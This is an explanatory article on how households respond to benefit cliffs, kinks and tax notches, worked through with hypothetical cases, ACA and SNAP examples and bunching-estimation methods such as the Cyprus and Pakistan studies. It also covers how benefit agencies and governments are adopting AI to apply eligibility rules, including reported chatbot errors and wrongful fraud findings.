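# How people adapt to benefit cliffs and tax thresholds, and what to expect when AI applies the rules

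## Thresholds, cliffs and the systems that apply them

Governments decide who owes a tax and who receives a benefit by comparing facts about people, such as their income, savings, age, household and hours of work, with legal limits called thresholds. People who know where a threshold lies can often arrange to be on the better side of it, for example by turning down a few hours of work. These adjustments change what a rule costs and whom it reaches, so anyone who sets a rule has to forecast them, and economists have spent several decades learning how. Forecasting is now more complicated because benefit agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to apply their rules, and claimants can use it too.

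### One household

Dana is a hypothetical worker with one child and an hourly wage. She pays 10 percent income tax on anything she earns above $20,000 a year. She receives a $3,000 food benefit, which the agency cuts by 30 cents for every dollar she earns above $20,000, so it reaches zero at $30,000. She also receives a $4,000 child-care grant if she earns no more than $32,000.

| Dana's earnings | Tax | Food benefit | Child-care grant | Left to spend |
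|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $27,000 |
| $24,000 | $400 | $1,800 | $4,000 | $29,400 |
| $30,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $33,000 |
| $32,000 | $1,200 | $0 | $4,000 | $34,800 |
| $33,000 | $1,300 | $0 | $0 | $31,700 |
| $36,500 | $1,650 | $0 | $0 | $34,850 |

Suppose Dana earns $24,000 and takes an extra shift for $100. She pays $10 more in tax and loses $30 of food benefit, so she keeps $60. Her marginal tax rate, the share of an extra dollar she loses to tax and reduced benefits combined, is 40 percent, although the rate in tax law is only 10 percent. The gradual withdrawal of the food benefit is called a taper.

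A kink is a point where the marginal tax rate changes. Dana reaches one at $20,000, where her rate jumps from zero to 40 percent, and another at $30,000, where it falls to 10 percent because she has no food benefit left to withdraw. At both points she keeps what she already has, and only the rate on further earnings changes. A notch is a point where the total tax or benefit changes at once, and it is a benefit cliff if a small rise in income leaves the household worse off. Dana reaches a cliff at $32,000, where one more dollar of earnings costs her the whole grant. She has $34,800 to spend at that point and won't have as much again until she earns about $36,444. Economists call the incomes in between the dominated range because at any of them she has less money than she would have at $32,000.

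Some notches reward people for crossing them. Mississippi pays unemployment insurance only to people who earned at least $780 in the best quarter of a reference period, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI in American benefit offices. A worker there who earned $770 in their best quarter has a good reason to earn another $10.

If a researcher sorted many households facing Dana's rules by income, they should find a cluster at or just below $32,000. This is bunching, an unusual concentration of people at or beside a threshold. A smaller cluster may form at $20,000, among people who would work an extra shift for the full wage but not for 60 percent of it. No cluster should form at $30,000, because earning another dollar becomes more worthwhile there. People bunch only if they know the rule and can choose their hours. Many lack both the knowledge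 and the flexibility, obstacles that economists call friction.

### Why rules have thresholds

A legislature could remove Dana's cliff by tapering the grant, but it might not, partly because of the cost. If the grant shrank by 20 cents for each dollar of income above $32,000, it would run out at $52,000. The state would have to pay partial grants to everyone in between, or start the taper lower and give poorer families less. The taper would also add 20 percentage points to the marginal tax rate across the range where it applied. A hard cutoff at $32,000 costs less and keeps the whole grant for families below it.

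A second reason is that nobody can observe need directly, so rules rely on facts that a caseworker can check, such as a pay slip or the number of people at an address. For Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, the Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *Use Case Best Practice Guide* lists the traditional tests as income, household composition, residency and membership of an eligible category. Such facts are only a rough measure of need, so people can qualify for help without needing it more.

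A line is also simpler to apply than a taper. The agency needs to know only which side of the line Dana is on, whereas a taper requires her exact income and a correction to her payments whenever that income changes. A claimant can also check a line herself, which matters because many people never claim what the law offers them. Verhagen (2024), in *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance*, calls incomplete take-up of such benefits "the rule rather than the exception".

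### How people respond

Suppose Dana expects to earn $33,000 this year, just past her cliff. She can respond to a rule like this in broadly five ways.

- **Work differently.** She turns down shifts until her earnings fall to $32,000.
- **Report differently.** She leaves cash from weekend babysitting off the form. She might also do something perfectly legal, such as paying into a pension if the rule deducts contributions.
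- **Shift the date.** She asks her employer to pay the December bonus in January, so that it counts toward next year.
- **Change the household.** If the rule counts a partner's earnings, she and her partner may put off marrying or keep separate addresses.
- **Alter another fact the rule measures.** Many rules test more than income. A savings limit gives her a reason to spend her savings or move them to a relative, and a work requirement gives her a reason to collect proof of volunteering or of an exemption.

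Some of these responses are manipulation, which here means changing or misreporting a measured fact to obtain a decision, without changing the need or merit it stands for. Moving savings to a cousin for a month is a clear case. Turning down shifts is less clear, because Dana's income before benefits really does fall.

The distinction matters because different responses can look the same in the agency's records. Whether Dana drops a shift, hides some cash or postpones a bonus, the records may show $31,900. If she drops the shift, the economy loses her work and the treasury loses the tax on it. Postponing the bonus delays the tax a little and does almost no harm to the economy. Correctly predicting how many people will report income just below $32,000 is therefore not enough to predict how much the economy and the treasury will lose.

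### What software can do to a rule

Software has long been able to apply fixed rules. The legislature has set the threshold at $32,000, and the program compares Dana's income with it, which she could do herself. AI mostly adds the ability to do the work around that comparison, such as reading documents, matching records and answering questions.

Software can also score people with a rule learned from data. A developer gives a program past cases and their outcomes, such as which files turned out to contain a mistake, and the program finds patterns that it uses to score each new file. The agency picks a score above which it investigates, refuses or pays. This cutoff is still a threshold, but the score combines many facts and Dana never sees it, so she cannot stop one dollar short of the cutoff and can only guess which facts count against her.

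Finally, software could change the rule's own numbers. If it detected that incomes cluster just below the $32,000 limit, it might raise the limit to $34,000 or replace the cliff with a taper, without a new vote by the legislature. The yearly increases that keep many benefit limits in line with prices are still a fixed rule, because the legislature wrote the formula and the program only applies it. If software chose the numbers, households and the schedule would adapt to each other, and the results would depend heavily on how often the schedule changed.

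### What governments do now

Member governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, are adopting AI carefully. Frey, Wijker and Hyee (2025), in *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries*, found that the common uses are helping clients, automating back-office work and detecting fraud. Verhagen, who studied minimum-income benefits and unemployment assistance through surveys and interviews, describes AI that informs people, identifies undue payments, notifies people that they are eligible, and determines eligibility by applying fixed criteria already set in statute. Verhagen expects faster decisions and better take-up, but warns of systematically biased assessments. Better take-up would also matter to forecasters, because people who have never heard of a benefit do not bunch below its limit, and a system that notifies them may teach them where the limit is.

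The push is stronger in the United States, where it comes from a notch. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the national food aid scheme. Blake explains in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that, under President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefits. A state that hands out $1 billion a year would owe nothing toward benefits at an error rate of 5.9 percent and $50 million at 6 percent. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, and the Brookings Institution calculated that 35 states could have to contribute based on that year's figures.

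So states now have their own threshold to get under, and several have bought AI to help. Michigan had begun using it to review more SNAP cases by March 2026, according to News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The tool combines AI with hand-written indicators to check for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that scores possible errors by risk, so that staff can check the most likely ones first. West Virginia bought the same product and expects to have it fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning, and in August 2026 seven members of Congress objected to spending it on what they called "new and relatively unproven technology".

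The early results are inconclusive. Blake reports that Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. State officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly, and without that number nobody can tell how much trouble the tool causes claimants and staff. SAS puts Nevada's gain at $130,000 in monthly overpayments over the first two months, and the state says there have been no delays or wrongful denials. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for evidence that the state's tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from second-language speakers.

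An earlier Michigan system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them. The main SNAP error rate also leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away, as a finance expert points out in Blake's article. A state could therefore lower its rate by refusing doubtful cases, which would be manipulation in the same sense that applies to Dana's savings.

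States are also bringing AI into other programmes. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, from June 2026, some are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to make unemployment claims easier to start. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks take effect in Medicaid and SNAP in 2027, and states are giving some of the extra work to AI. In its guide, the Tiger Team expects Medicaid agencies to check compliance at least quarterly, making eligibility a continuous process. Dana would then be checked against her threshold several times a year.

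Officials generally say that people still make the final decisions. Missouri's Department of Social Services uses AI as an administrative assistant, and only trained caseworkers make final eligibility decisions, according to a June 2026 profile in AI Magazine. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have given similar assurances, and the Tiger Team recommends that agencies prohibit fully automated denials. These policy statements do not show how often caseworkers overrule the system, or whether they could. In Arkansas, where an algorithm set the hours of home care that Medicaid paid for, the lawyer Kevin De Liban told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. One woman with cerebral palsy, interviewed by Context, had her daily help cut from eight hours to five in 2016.

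Ho and colleagues found that some US federal rules reserve benefit decisions for civil servants while others tell states to outsource their technology, which leaves states unsure how much a machine may do. They also quote one state's claim that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules" and cleared a backlog of claims in a month. If that is accurate, the system is already learning rules as well as applying them, and a program that infers the law from past decisions will also learn the mistakes in them.

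Chatbots can misstate even a fixed rule. Ho and colleagues tested unemployment chatbots in 25 states and asked harder questions of the five that ran on generative AI. Those five did well on questions about quitting a job but badly on numbers and dates. Florida's chatbot stated the earnings formula correctly but then concluded that $7,000 was less than one and a half times $3,000. Mississippi's applied the $780 minimum to the whole reference period instead of the highest-earning quarter. South Dakota's cited a $1,700 threshold that the researchers could not find in any public document. The tests date from July 2025, and models have become much better at arithmetic since. Such errors still matter for forecasting because people respond to the threshold they believe applies, and a chatbot can change that belief without any change in the law.

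The United Arab Emirates has announced plans that point toward software that changes a rule's own numbers. On April 14, 2025, it said it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones, under a new Regulatory Intelligence Office (Akin Gump, *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, 2025). The system would "regularly suggest updates" and speed up legislation by as much as 70 percent, according to *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* (Schneier on Security). A government white paper released in January 2026 describes a live digital copy of the country's regulations that would monitor data in real time, simulate economic and social effects, and propose amendments (UAE Legislation, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026).

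Under the white paper, AI only proposes changes, and humans remain the decision-makers at every critical point. The government had already stated in UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) that human legislators would approve and issue regulations. Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that a decree-law of December 2026 lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions but forbids AI systems to exercise discretionary powers. Choosing an income limit would seem to be a clear case of discretion. None of these plans lets software change an eligibility limit or a taper on its own authority, so AI does not yet have this role. There is little technical obstacle to it. The Tiger Team already advises developers to build Medicaid rules as separate components that an agency can update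 quickly, and a program that can propose a new limit would need little more than permission to enter it.

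## Drawing the schedule a household faces

To forecast how people will respond to a limit, an analyst needs to know what they would gain or lose by crossing it. For one household, the analyst adds up earnings and benefits, subtracts taxes and any bill that a lost benefit used to cover, and repeats the calculation at higher and higher earnings. The steps should be small, with extra calculations one dollar below and one dollar above every legal limit, because a table in steps of $5,000 can miss a cliff. This was easy with Dana's invented rules. Real rules are more complicated, and American health insurance is a good example to practise on because one of its cliffs has just come back.

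### The price of one dollar in 2026

Americans without health insurance from an employer or a government programme can buy it on the marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act (ACA) set up. The federal government pays part of the price through a premium tax credit. Congress suspended the upper income limit on this credit from 2021 to 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Insurance Premium Tax Credit and Cost-Sharing Reductions* (2026), the limit returned on January 1, 2026, at 400 percent of the federal poverty level (FPL), an income line that varies with household size. The limit for a single person outside Alaska and Hawaii is $62,600.

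The credit is the price of a benchmark plan minus the buyer's contribution, which is a percentage of income. The benchmark is the second-cheapest "silver"-tier plan where the buyer lives. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-25* (2025) sets the contribution at 9.96 percent of income for 2026 incomes between 300 and 400 percent of the FPL.

Ruth is a hypothetical single woman of 60 whose employer offers no health plan. The average benchmark premium at her age is $15,914 a year, according to *How Will the Loss of Enhanced Premium Tax Credits Affect Older Adults?* (2026) by the health research organisation KFF. If her income is $62,600, she contributes 9.96 percent of that income, or $6,235, and the premium tax credit covers the other $9,679. If her income is $62,601, she gets no credit.

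| Ruth's income | She pays for the plan | Credit | Left after the premium, before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46,950 | $4,676 | $11,238 | $42,274 |
| $62,600 | $6,235 | $9,679 | $56,365 |
| $62,601 | $15,914 | $0 | $46,687 |
| $72,279 | $15,914 | $0 | $56,365 |

The last row would be her break-even point if she paid no tax. Since she does, she has to earn more than $9,679 to replace $9,679. The calculation for any cliff is:

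extra earnings needed = benefit lost ÷ share of each further dollar kept

Payroll taxes take 7.65 percent of Ruth's wages. Federal income tax takes another 12 or perhaps 22 percent, at the rates given in economist Jeremy Horpedahl's *Poverty Lines Are Hard to Define* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025). At 12 percent, she keeps 80.35 cents of each extra dollar and must earn $12,046 more to break even. At 22 percent, she keeps 70.35 cents and must earn $13,758 more. Her dominated range therefore runs from $62,601 to somewhere between $74,600 and $76,400, which means she needs a raise of about a fifth to get past it. A state income tax would extend the range further.

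The drop is so large that Ruth has about as much left from an income of $62,601 as she would from $48,850. This estimate uses her marginal tax rate just below the line, which is nearly 30 percent because she loses 9.96 cents of credit with each extra dollar, on top of her taxes.

She could reduce her loss by switching to the cheapest "bronze" plan, at an average of $11,625, but she would then typically pay the first $7,476 of her medical bills herself, compared with $5,304 on a silver plan. A fair comparison uses the same plan on both sides of the line, and with a bronze plan crossing it still costs her $9,679, because she can spend the same credit on either tier.

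The cliff is much higher in some places than in others. In *Mapping the Uneven Burden of Rising ACA Marketplace Premium Payments* (2025), KFF calculated how much more a 60-year-old just over the line would pay in 2026 than under the expired rules, which capped the contribution at 8.5 percent of income. The increase was $22,452 in Wyoming and $4,469 in New York. A buyer just under the line now pays 9.96 percent of income, so those figures imply a cliff of about $21,550 in Wyoming and $3,570 in New York. Age matters as much, since premiums for older buyers can be up to three times those for younger ones. A young buyer whose benchmark plan costs less than $6,235 gets no credit at $62,600 and so faces no cliff.

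The credit also has a notch at the bottom. In states that have not expanded Medicaid, a person with slightly less than 100 percent of the FPL generally gets neither Medicaid nor the credit, as KFF explains in *Explaining Health Care Reform* (2026). With a little more income, the same person gets a credit worth most of the premium. People near this notch therefore have a reason to report more income, unlike people at Ruth's end, who have a reason to report less.

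All these numbers apply only through December. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-26* (2026) raises the contribution near the line to 10.22 percent for 2027, and the updated poverty guidelines move the limit for a single person to $63,840.

### Income guessed in advance

Ruth's limit applies to her income over the whole calendar year, which she cannot know until the year is nearly over. The government pays the credit to her insurer every month based on an estimate, and her tax return settles the difference. If she estimates $60,000, the government advances $9,938. If she then works some overtime and finishes the year at $62,700, she must repay all of it.

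The law used to limit such repayments for people who stayed under the line. From tax year 2026, everyone must repay the full excess, according to the IRS's *Questions and Answers on the Premium Tax Credit* (2025). Wrong guesses are common. Of the 8.6 million tax returns with advance payments in 2022, about 5.1 million were from households that had received too much and more than 2.3 million were from households that had received too little, according to the Congressional Research Service.

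Income other than overtime can also push a household over the line. The IRS counts capital gains and taxable withdrawals from retirement accounts, and it warns that a lump-sum Social Security payment or a cancelled credit card debt can raise a household's income sharply. This matters at Ruth's age because about a third of people in their early sixties who buy their own insurance are retired, according to KFF. A retired buyer might cross the line by selling shares to pay for a roof repair. She pays no payroll tax on that money, so her dominated range is a little shorter than Ruth's. She can also choose which year to sell.

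Other programmes, such as the food aid scheme SNAP, have monthly income limits. A roofer who earns most of his money in summer can exceed the limit in July, even if the same yearly income would qualify when spread evenly. Tax refunds come once a year. The Urban Institute's *Balancing at the Edge of the Cliff* (2022), a study of families receiving cash assistance, found that most would be better off with $2,300 more in earnings after counting taxes, benefits and child care. But benefits often shrink at a different time from when the refund arrives, so a family may not see the gain in its monthly budget. A schedule drawn in yearly totals doesn't show this problem, which matters because the family may well make its decisions by the month.

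Some rules also limit savings. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports disabled and older people with little income, can end for a single person with more than $2,000 in savings or a couple with more than $3,000, as Roll, Miller and Despard (2025) note in *The Impact of Benefits Cliffs and Asset Limits on Low-Wage Workers*. A schedule of earnings does not show this notch, so the forecaster needs a second schedule that holds earnings fixed and lets savings rise. The second schedule is seldom necessary for SNAP because only a handful of states still limit savings, according to the Atlanta Fed's *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

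### When several benefits shrink together

Ruth has one benefit to lose, but a working parent may have several, and the rates at which they shrink add up. SNAP benefits fall by 24 to 36 cents for each extra dollar of earnings, according to *Making Work Pay* (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026). The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a federal wage supplement for low earners, shrinks by 21 cents per dollar for a family with two or three children. Income tax takes 10 to 12 cents and payroll tax 7.65. A parent in all of these ranges at once loses between 63 and 77 cents of each extra dollar.

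SNAP benefits can also end before they have tapered to zero. The benefit depends on income after deductions for certain expenses, but most households must also pass a test on income before deductions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Solving Benefit Cliffs in SNAP* points out that a household with large deductions can still be receiving a sizeable benefit when its income before deductions reaches the limit, and it then loses the whole benefit. In a comment on Economist Writing Every Day's *Benefit Cliff Data*, Horpedahl calls this cliff largely accidental, because the government raised the average benefit by about 21 percent in 2021 without changing the income limit.

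The Georgetown centre gives the example of a family of four that earns $41,500 and receives $3,600 a year in SNAP. A $700 raise takes it over the federal limit of 130 percent of the FPL and leaves it $2,900 worse off. If the family is also losing EITC and paying tax at 10 percent, it keeps about 61 cents of each extra dollar and needs nearly $5,900 in further earnings to replace the benefit. Modelling SNAP alone would put that figure at $3,600. States may raise the SNAP limit as far as 200 percent of the FPL, so the same family could reach the cliff at about $41,800 in one state and $64,300 in another.

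Free calculators now automate most of this work. The Atlanta Fed has one covering many programmes and places, and PolicyEngine's *CliffWatch* draws the curve for a household in a chosen state. Users still have to interpret the results carefully. The Atlanta Fed leaves out probational periods, which vary by state and programme, so its dashboard may show an abrupt loss when the real loss is delayed.

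A more serious mistake is to assume that the household receives every benefit for which it qualifies, since it cannot lose a benefit it never claimed. *The Marginal Net Taxation of Americans' Labor Supply* (Altig, Auerbach and colleagues, 2020) added $1,000 to the earnings of households from a national survey and calculated the change in their taxes and benefits over the rest of their lives. For the poorest fifth, the median lifetime marginal rate was 37.5 percent with realistic take-up and 48.8 percent with full take-up. The paper also found that the typical household in this group could cut its rate by 97.5 percentage points by moving to another state, which is a strong reason not to draw a single national schedule for the poor.

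### How common are true cliffs?

In late 2025 Michael Green, a Wall Street strategist profiled in *Wall Street strategist explains today's political rage with a poverty line* (Ma 2025), argued that a "Valley of Death" traps American families and that a family earning $100,000 is effectively worse off each month than one earning $40,000. Horpedahl checked this claim with the Atlanta Fed's calculator, using a couple in Lynchburg, Virginia, with two small children and a generous set of benefits.

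Green was wrong about the endpoints, because the Lynchburg family had about $20,000 more when it earned $100,000 than when it earned $40,000. But between about $45,000 and $62,000 it gained almost nothing from earning more. At $63,000 it reached its only true cliff, where it lost SNAP and was no better off than at about $40,000.

The Atlanta Fed calls such a stretch a plateau. Forecasters should distinguish it from a cliff because the incentives differ. Without friction, nobody who cared only about money and leisure would settle in the dominated range just above a cliff, so a cliff should produce a gap in the earnings distribution there and bunching just below. On a plateau, people have little reason to earn more, but no specific earnings level at which to stop. An ordinary taper, like the 9.96 cents Ruth loses from each extra dollar below her line, discourages earning more less than a plateau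 does.

Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from ignoring this distinction. *Effective Marginal Tax Rates/Benefit Cliffs*, from ASPE, a research office in the US health department, uses "cliff" only when the lost benefits equal or exceed the raise that triggered the loss. Bandoch, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Stranded by the Safety Net*, apply it to any loss of all or a substantial part of a household's benefits. Chiarenza (2023), in *The benefits cliff, explained*, cites a federal estimate that more than three million households with children would face "a benefits cliff or plateau" if their income rose, a total that counts cliffs and plateaus together.

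Few households face a benefit cliff under strict definitions. ASPE estimated in 2019 that 3 percent of households with a child-care subsidy would lose all of it after a $2,000 raise. In the three states that the Urban Institute studied, fewer than 6 percent of families on cash assistance and below the poverty level would lose more in reduced benefits and higher child-care costs than they gained from a $2,300 raise. Altig and colleagues estimated that 5.1 percent of the poorest fifth face a marginal rate above 100 percent, but their rate is measured over a lifetime and includes future taxes.

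Steep losses short of a cliff are far more common. ASPE found a median marginal rate of 51 percent for households with children just above the poverty level, and between a quarter and two-thirds of the families the Urban Institute examined would have kept less than half of their raise. These figures depend on which households are counted. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), arguing that near-total losses are rare, cited official 2012 figures showing that three-quarters of all families between 100 and 150 percent of the poverty line, including those without children, faced rates below 45 percent.

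The low counts are convincing, but each describes only one small raise from a household's present income. A parent whose pay rises by $20,000 over several years gets the equivalent of ten $2,000 raises, and has many more chances to meet a cliff than the 3 percent figure reflects. For this reason, Bandoch and colleagues write that cliffs could affect every recipient at some point, though they concede that the number who meet one in a given year is unclear. ASPE's estimates also predate the 2021 SNAP increase. If Horpedahl is right that the increase created the SNAP cliff, the share of families facing a cliff today is probably higher than in the 2019 figures.

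## Measuring the response from pile-ups in the data

A tax or benefit schedule shows what crossing a threshold costs, but not how many people will rearrange their affairs to avoid that cost. To estimate that number, economists usually count the people bunched beside an existing threshold. Emmanuel Saez showed in 2010 how to convert such a count into an elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage change in reported taxable income when the share of extra income a person keeps changes by one percent. Forecasters want the elasticity because they can estimate it from an existing tax and apply it to one that does not exist yet.

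The method needs exact incomes for many people. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, links the method's popularity to the growing availability of administrative data such as tax records. Surveys are rarely accurate enough. For example, someone who earns exactly 10,000 but tells the interviewer "about ten and a half thousand" does not appear in the pile-up.

### From a count to an elasticity

In 2004 Cyprus moved its income tax threshold to 10,000 Cypriot pounds, or about €17,000. The marginal tax rate rises from zero to 20 percent there, which makes the threshold a kink. In *Bunching and Adjustment Costs*, Mavrokonstantis and Seibold (2022) used the country's tax records to measure the bunching among wage earners in four steps.

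1. They sorted people by taxable income into bins 50 pounds wide and counted the people in each bin.
2. They marked off the zone around 10,000 pounds where they could see a pile-up, leaving some room for people who had aimed at the threshold and narrowly missed.
3. They fitted a smooth curve to the bins outside the zone and continued it across the gap. The curve was a ninth-order polynomial, a formula with enough terms to follow a distribution that bends several times. It stands for the counterfactual, meaning the number of people each bin would have held without the kink.
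4. They counted the people in the zone and subtracted the number under the curve. The remainder, divided by the height of the curve in a single bin, is the excess mass.

In the first year the excess mass was 1.04. Suppose the curve was at 100 people per 50-pound bin. The zone then held 104 more people than expected from the curve. In the standard account, these people would have earned slightly more than 10,000 pounds if the tax had not started there. Everyone within a certain distance above the line comes down to it, while people farther up cut back a little but stay above. There are two people for every pound of income, so the 104 extra people would have been spread over the 52 pounds above the line, and the one who came down the farthest gave up 52 pounds of income.

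The invented 100 cancels out, because doubling it would double both the extra people and the number who fit into each pound. So the income change is simply the excess mass times the width of a bin:

income change = 1.04 × 50 = 52 pounds

The elasticity compares this change with the incentive behind it, both as proportions:

elasticity = (income change ÷ threshold) ÷ (rise in marginal tax rate ÷ share kept below the threshold)

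elasticity = (52 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 1.00) = 0.026

People cut their incomes by at most about half a percent when the share they kept fell by 20 percent. If that responsiveness held elsewhere, a reform that reduced the share people keep by 10 percent would lower their reported incomes by about a quarter of a percent. This response is very small, even though a spike of twice the expected height looks large on a graph.

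The stakes at a kink are small too. By stopping at £10,000, someone who would otherwise have earned £10,052 avoids £10.40 in tax but gives up £41.60 of take-home pay. Counting the effort she saves, she comes out only about £5 a year ahead under the formula's assumptions, so mild friction would be enough to keep her from adjusting her earnings. A small pile-up at a kink may therefore mean that people hardly care about the tax, or that they care but do not find it worth the trouble to respond. The Cypriot pile-up did grow over the next two years.

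### What a notch adds

Friction is easier to measure at a notch, where some people have a clear reason to move. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used about a million tax returns a year from Pakistan, where a higher bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income. A self-employed man who earned 300,000 rupees owed 5 percent of it, or 15,000 rupees. If he earned one rupee more, he owed 7.5 percent, or 22,500. As with Ruth's premium tax credit, the dominated range is the amount he lost (7,500 rupees) divided by the share he kept of each further rupee (92.5 percent), which comes to 8,108 rupees.

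Without friction this range would be empty, however much or little people like work. An analyst can therefore measure how common friction is by dividing the number of people in the range by the number expected from the smooth curve. Kleven and Waseem found that 50 to 80 percent of self-employed people and about 90 percent of wage earners in these ranges had not responded.

These shares can be used to correct the pile-up for friction. If 80 percent of the people with the most to gain stayed put, only a fifth of the potential bunchers moved, and the pile-up would be five times as large without friction. For wage earners it would be ten times as large. The correction is probably too small, because people farther above the notch gain less from moving down, so friction should hold back more of them. Kleven and Waseem therefore treat the corrected figure as a lower estimate. For an upper estimate,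 they use the income where the actual counts rejoin the smooth curve, since even the most responsive people moved down from no higher than that.

The table gives their results at four of the notches, excluding people who reported income in whole thousands. For wage earners, they used only the first method.

| Notch, in rupees | Dominated range | Income response | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, 300,000 | 8,108 | 26,700 to 45,000 | 0.101 to 0.292 |
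| Self-employed, 400,000 | 11,111 | 35,300 to 46,700 | 0.095 to 0.172 |
| Self-employed, 500,000 | 14,286 | 22,600 to 76,200 | 0.017 to 0.282 |
| Wage earners, 700,000 | 11,351 | 12,400 | 0.002 |

The responses are large even though the elasticities are small, because a notch creates a very strong incentive for anyone near it. In Pakistan, someone who would otherwise earn 326,700 rupees can save about 9,500 in tax by earning 26,700 less. That is a marginal rate of 36 percent over that range, although the statutory rate is 7.5 percent. If Pakistan had instead applied the 7.5 percent rate only to income above 300,000 rupees, the kink formula with an elasticity of 0.1 would predict a response of about 800 rupees, a small fraction of the 26,700.

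The wage earners at 700,000 rupees are the extreme case. Their response barely exceeds the dominated range, so almost all of the bunching could have come from people who would have moved even with zero elasticity. At Dana's cliff, too, a household that would otherwise earn $34,000 has good reason to stop at $32,000 even if ordinary tax rates don't affect how much it works. A forecaster who took the pile-up at a cliff as evidence that people are very sensitive to taxes would badly overestimate the effect of a modest change in the taper.

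A 2008 change in Pakistan also allowed a direct comparison of notches and kinks. It let wage earners choose an alternative schedule that in effect turned each notch into kinks at higher incomes. The pile-ups disappeared at nearly all the old notches. Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks, although the marginal rates above them ranged from 20 to 60 percent.

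The tax returns suggest that the friction comes more from ignorance than from rigid working hours. People who had filed in earlier years were less likely to be just above a notch. A self-employed person who was just above one in 2006 was 13 percentage points more likely than others to be just above one in 2007, when the average chance was about 1 percent. Inflation was between 8 and 20 percent a year and the thresholds were fixed, so an unchanged job would not have kept someone there. Kleven and Waseem conclude that many of these people misunderstood the tax or paid no attention to it.

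### The part of the curve nobody can see

All of these estimates depend on the third step, where the analyst draws a curve through incomes that the threshold has already changed. At the Cypriot kink, the people who would have earned between 10,000 and 10,052 pounds are no longer in that range. People farther up have shifted down and closed the gap, so the data don't show how wide it was. If that range would have held 200 people per bin instead of 100, the 104 extra people came from within 26 pounds and the elasticity is 0.013. If it would have held 50, they came from up to 104 pounds away and the elasticity is 0.052.

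Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that more data of the same kind cannot determine the elasticity. The size of the pile-up provides one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the number of people who would have earned about that much anyway. Adding the rest of the income distribution does not help, because for any positive elasticity, some distribution of tastes and abilities would produce exactly the incomes in the data. They constructed an example distribution that resembles American tax data and has a kink at $20,000. It fits an elasticity of 0.2 if unusually many people would have chosen incomes near the kink anyway, and 0.8 if unusually few would have.

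In theory a notch avoids the problem, because nobody should choose an income just above it and the width of the empty gap depends on the elasticity. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that real data do not have such empty gaps. In the Pakistani data, the gaps were at least half full. To estimate the elasticity, Kleven and Waseem had to assume either that friction holds back about the same share of people throughout the affected range or that it explains everyone who remains there.

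The objection is mathematically correct, but how much it matters depends on how strange a curve one is willing to consider. A doubling of the population confined to 52 pounds of income would be very strange. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) makes this precise by limiting how fast the hidden part of the curve can change. Under that limit, a smaller kink leaves less doubt about the curve because it hides a shorter stretch, but it also attracts fewer bunchers, so chance affects the count more.

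In *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022) set a maximum steepness for the hidden curve and work out the lowest and highest elasticities consistent with it. They also use a form of Tobit regression, which predicts from taxpayers' characteristics how incomes would have been distributed without the kink, so the estimate depends less on the shape of one curve. They applied these methods to a kink in the American EITC. For married self-employed people, Saez's original calculation gives an elasticity of 0.77. The Tobit method gives 0.55, and with a conservative limit on steepness the elasticity could be as low as 0.48.

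That difference matters for policy because a standard formula for the best tax rate on top incomes gives 37 percent with an elasticity of 0.77 and 48 percent with one of 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people, however, the estimates hardly depended on the method. Bertanha and colleagues advise researchers to report results under several assumptions, since no test can establish which one is right. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) derives bounds from other assumptions about shape, such as a density that falls as income rises, and weaker assumptions give wider bounds.

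A better answer is to observe the missing curve somewhere else. Blomquist and colleagues show that researchers can identify the elasticity from two different tax schedules if the people facing them have the same mix of tastes and abilities and at least some of them face different tax rates. Mavrokonstantis and Seibold had data close to this for Cyprus. When they replaced their polynomial with the income distribution from 2003, the year before the kink arrived, the estimated bunching, if anything, rose slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the tax started at 9,000 pounds in 2003, so people earning 10,000 were already paying 20 percent on the last part of their income. But the income distribution was smooth near 10,000 that year, so the pile-up in 2004 was unlikely to be a natural feature of Cypriot wages.

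### When people miss the line

The formula also assumes that people land on the threshold, or at least inside the zone the analyst has marked off. Many people cannot control their income that precisely. A shop owner does not know her December sales in advance, and an employee may be choosing between two jobs, neither of which pays exactly the threshold amount.

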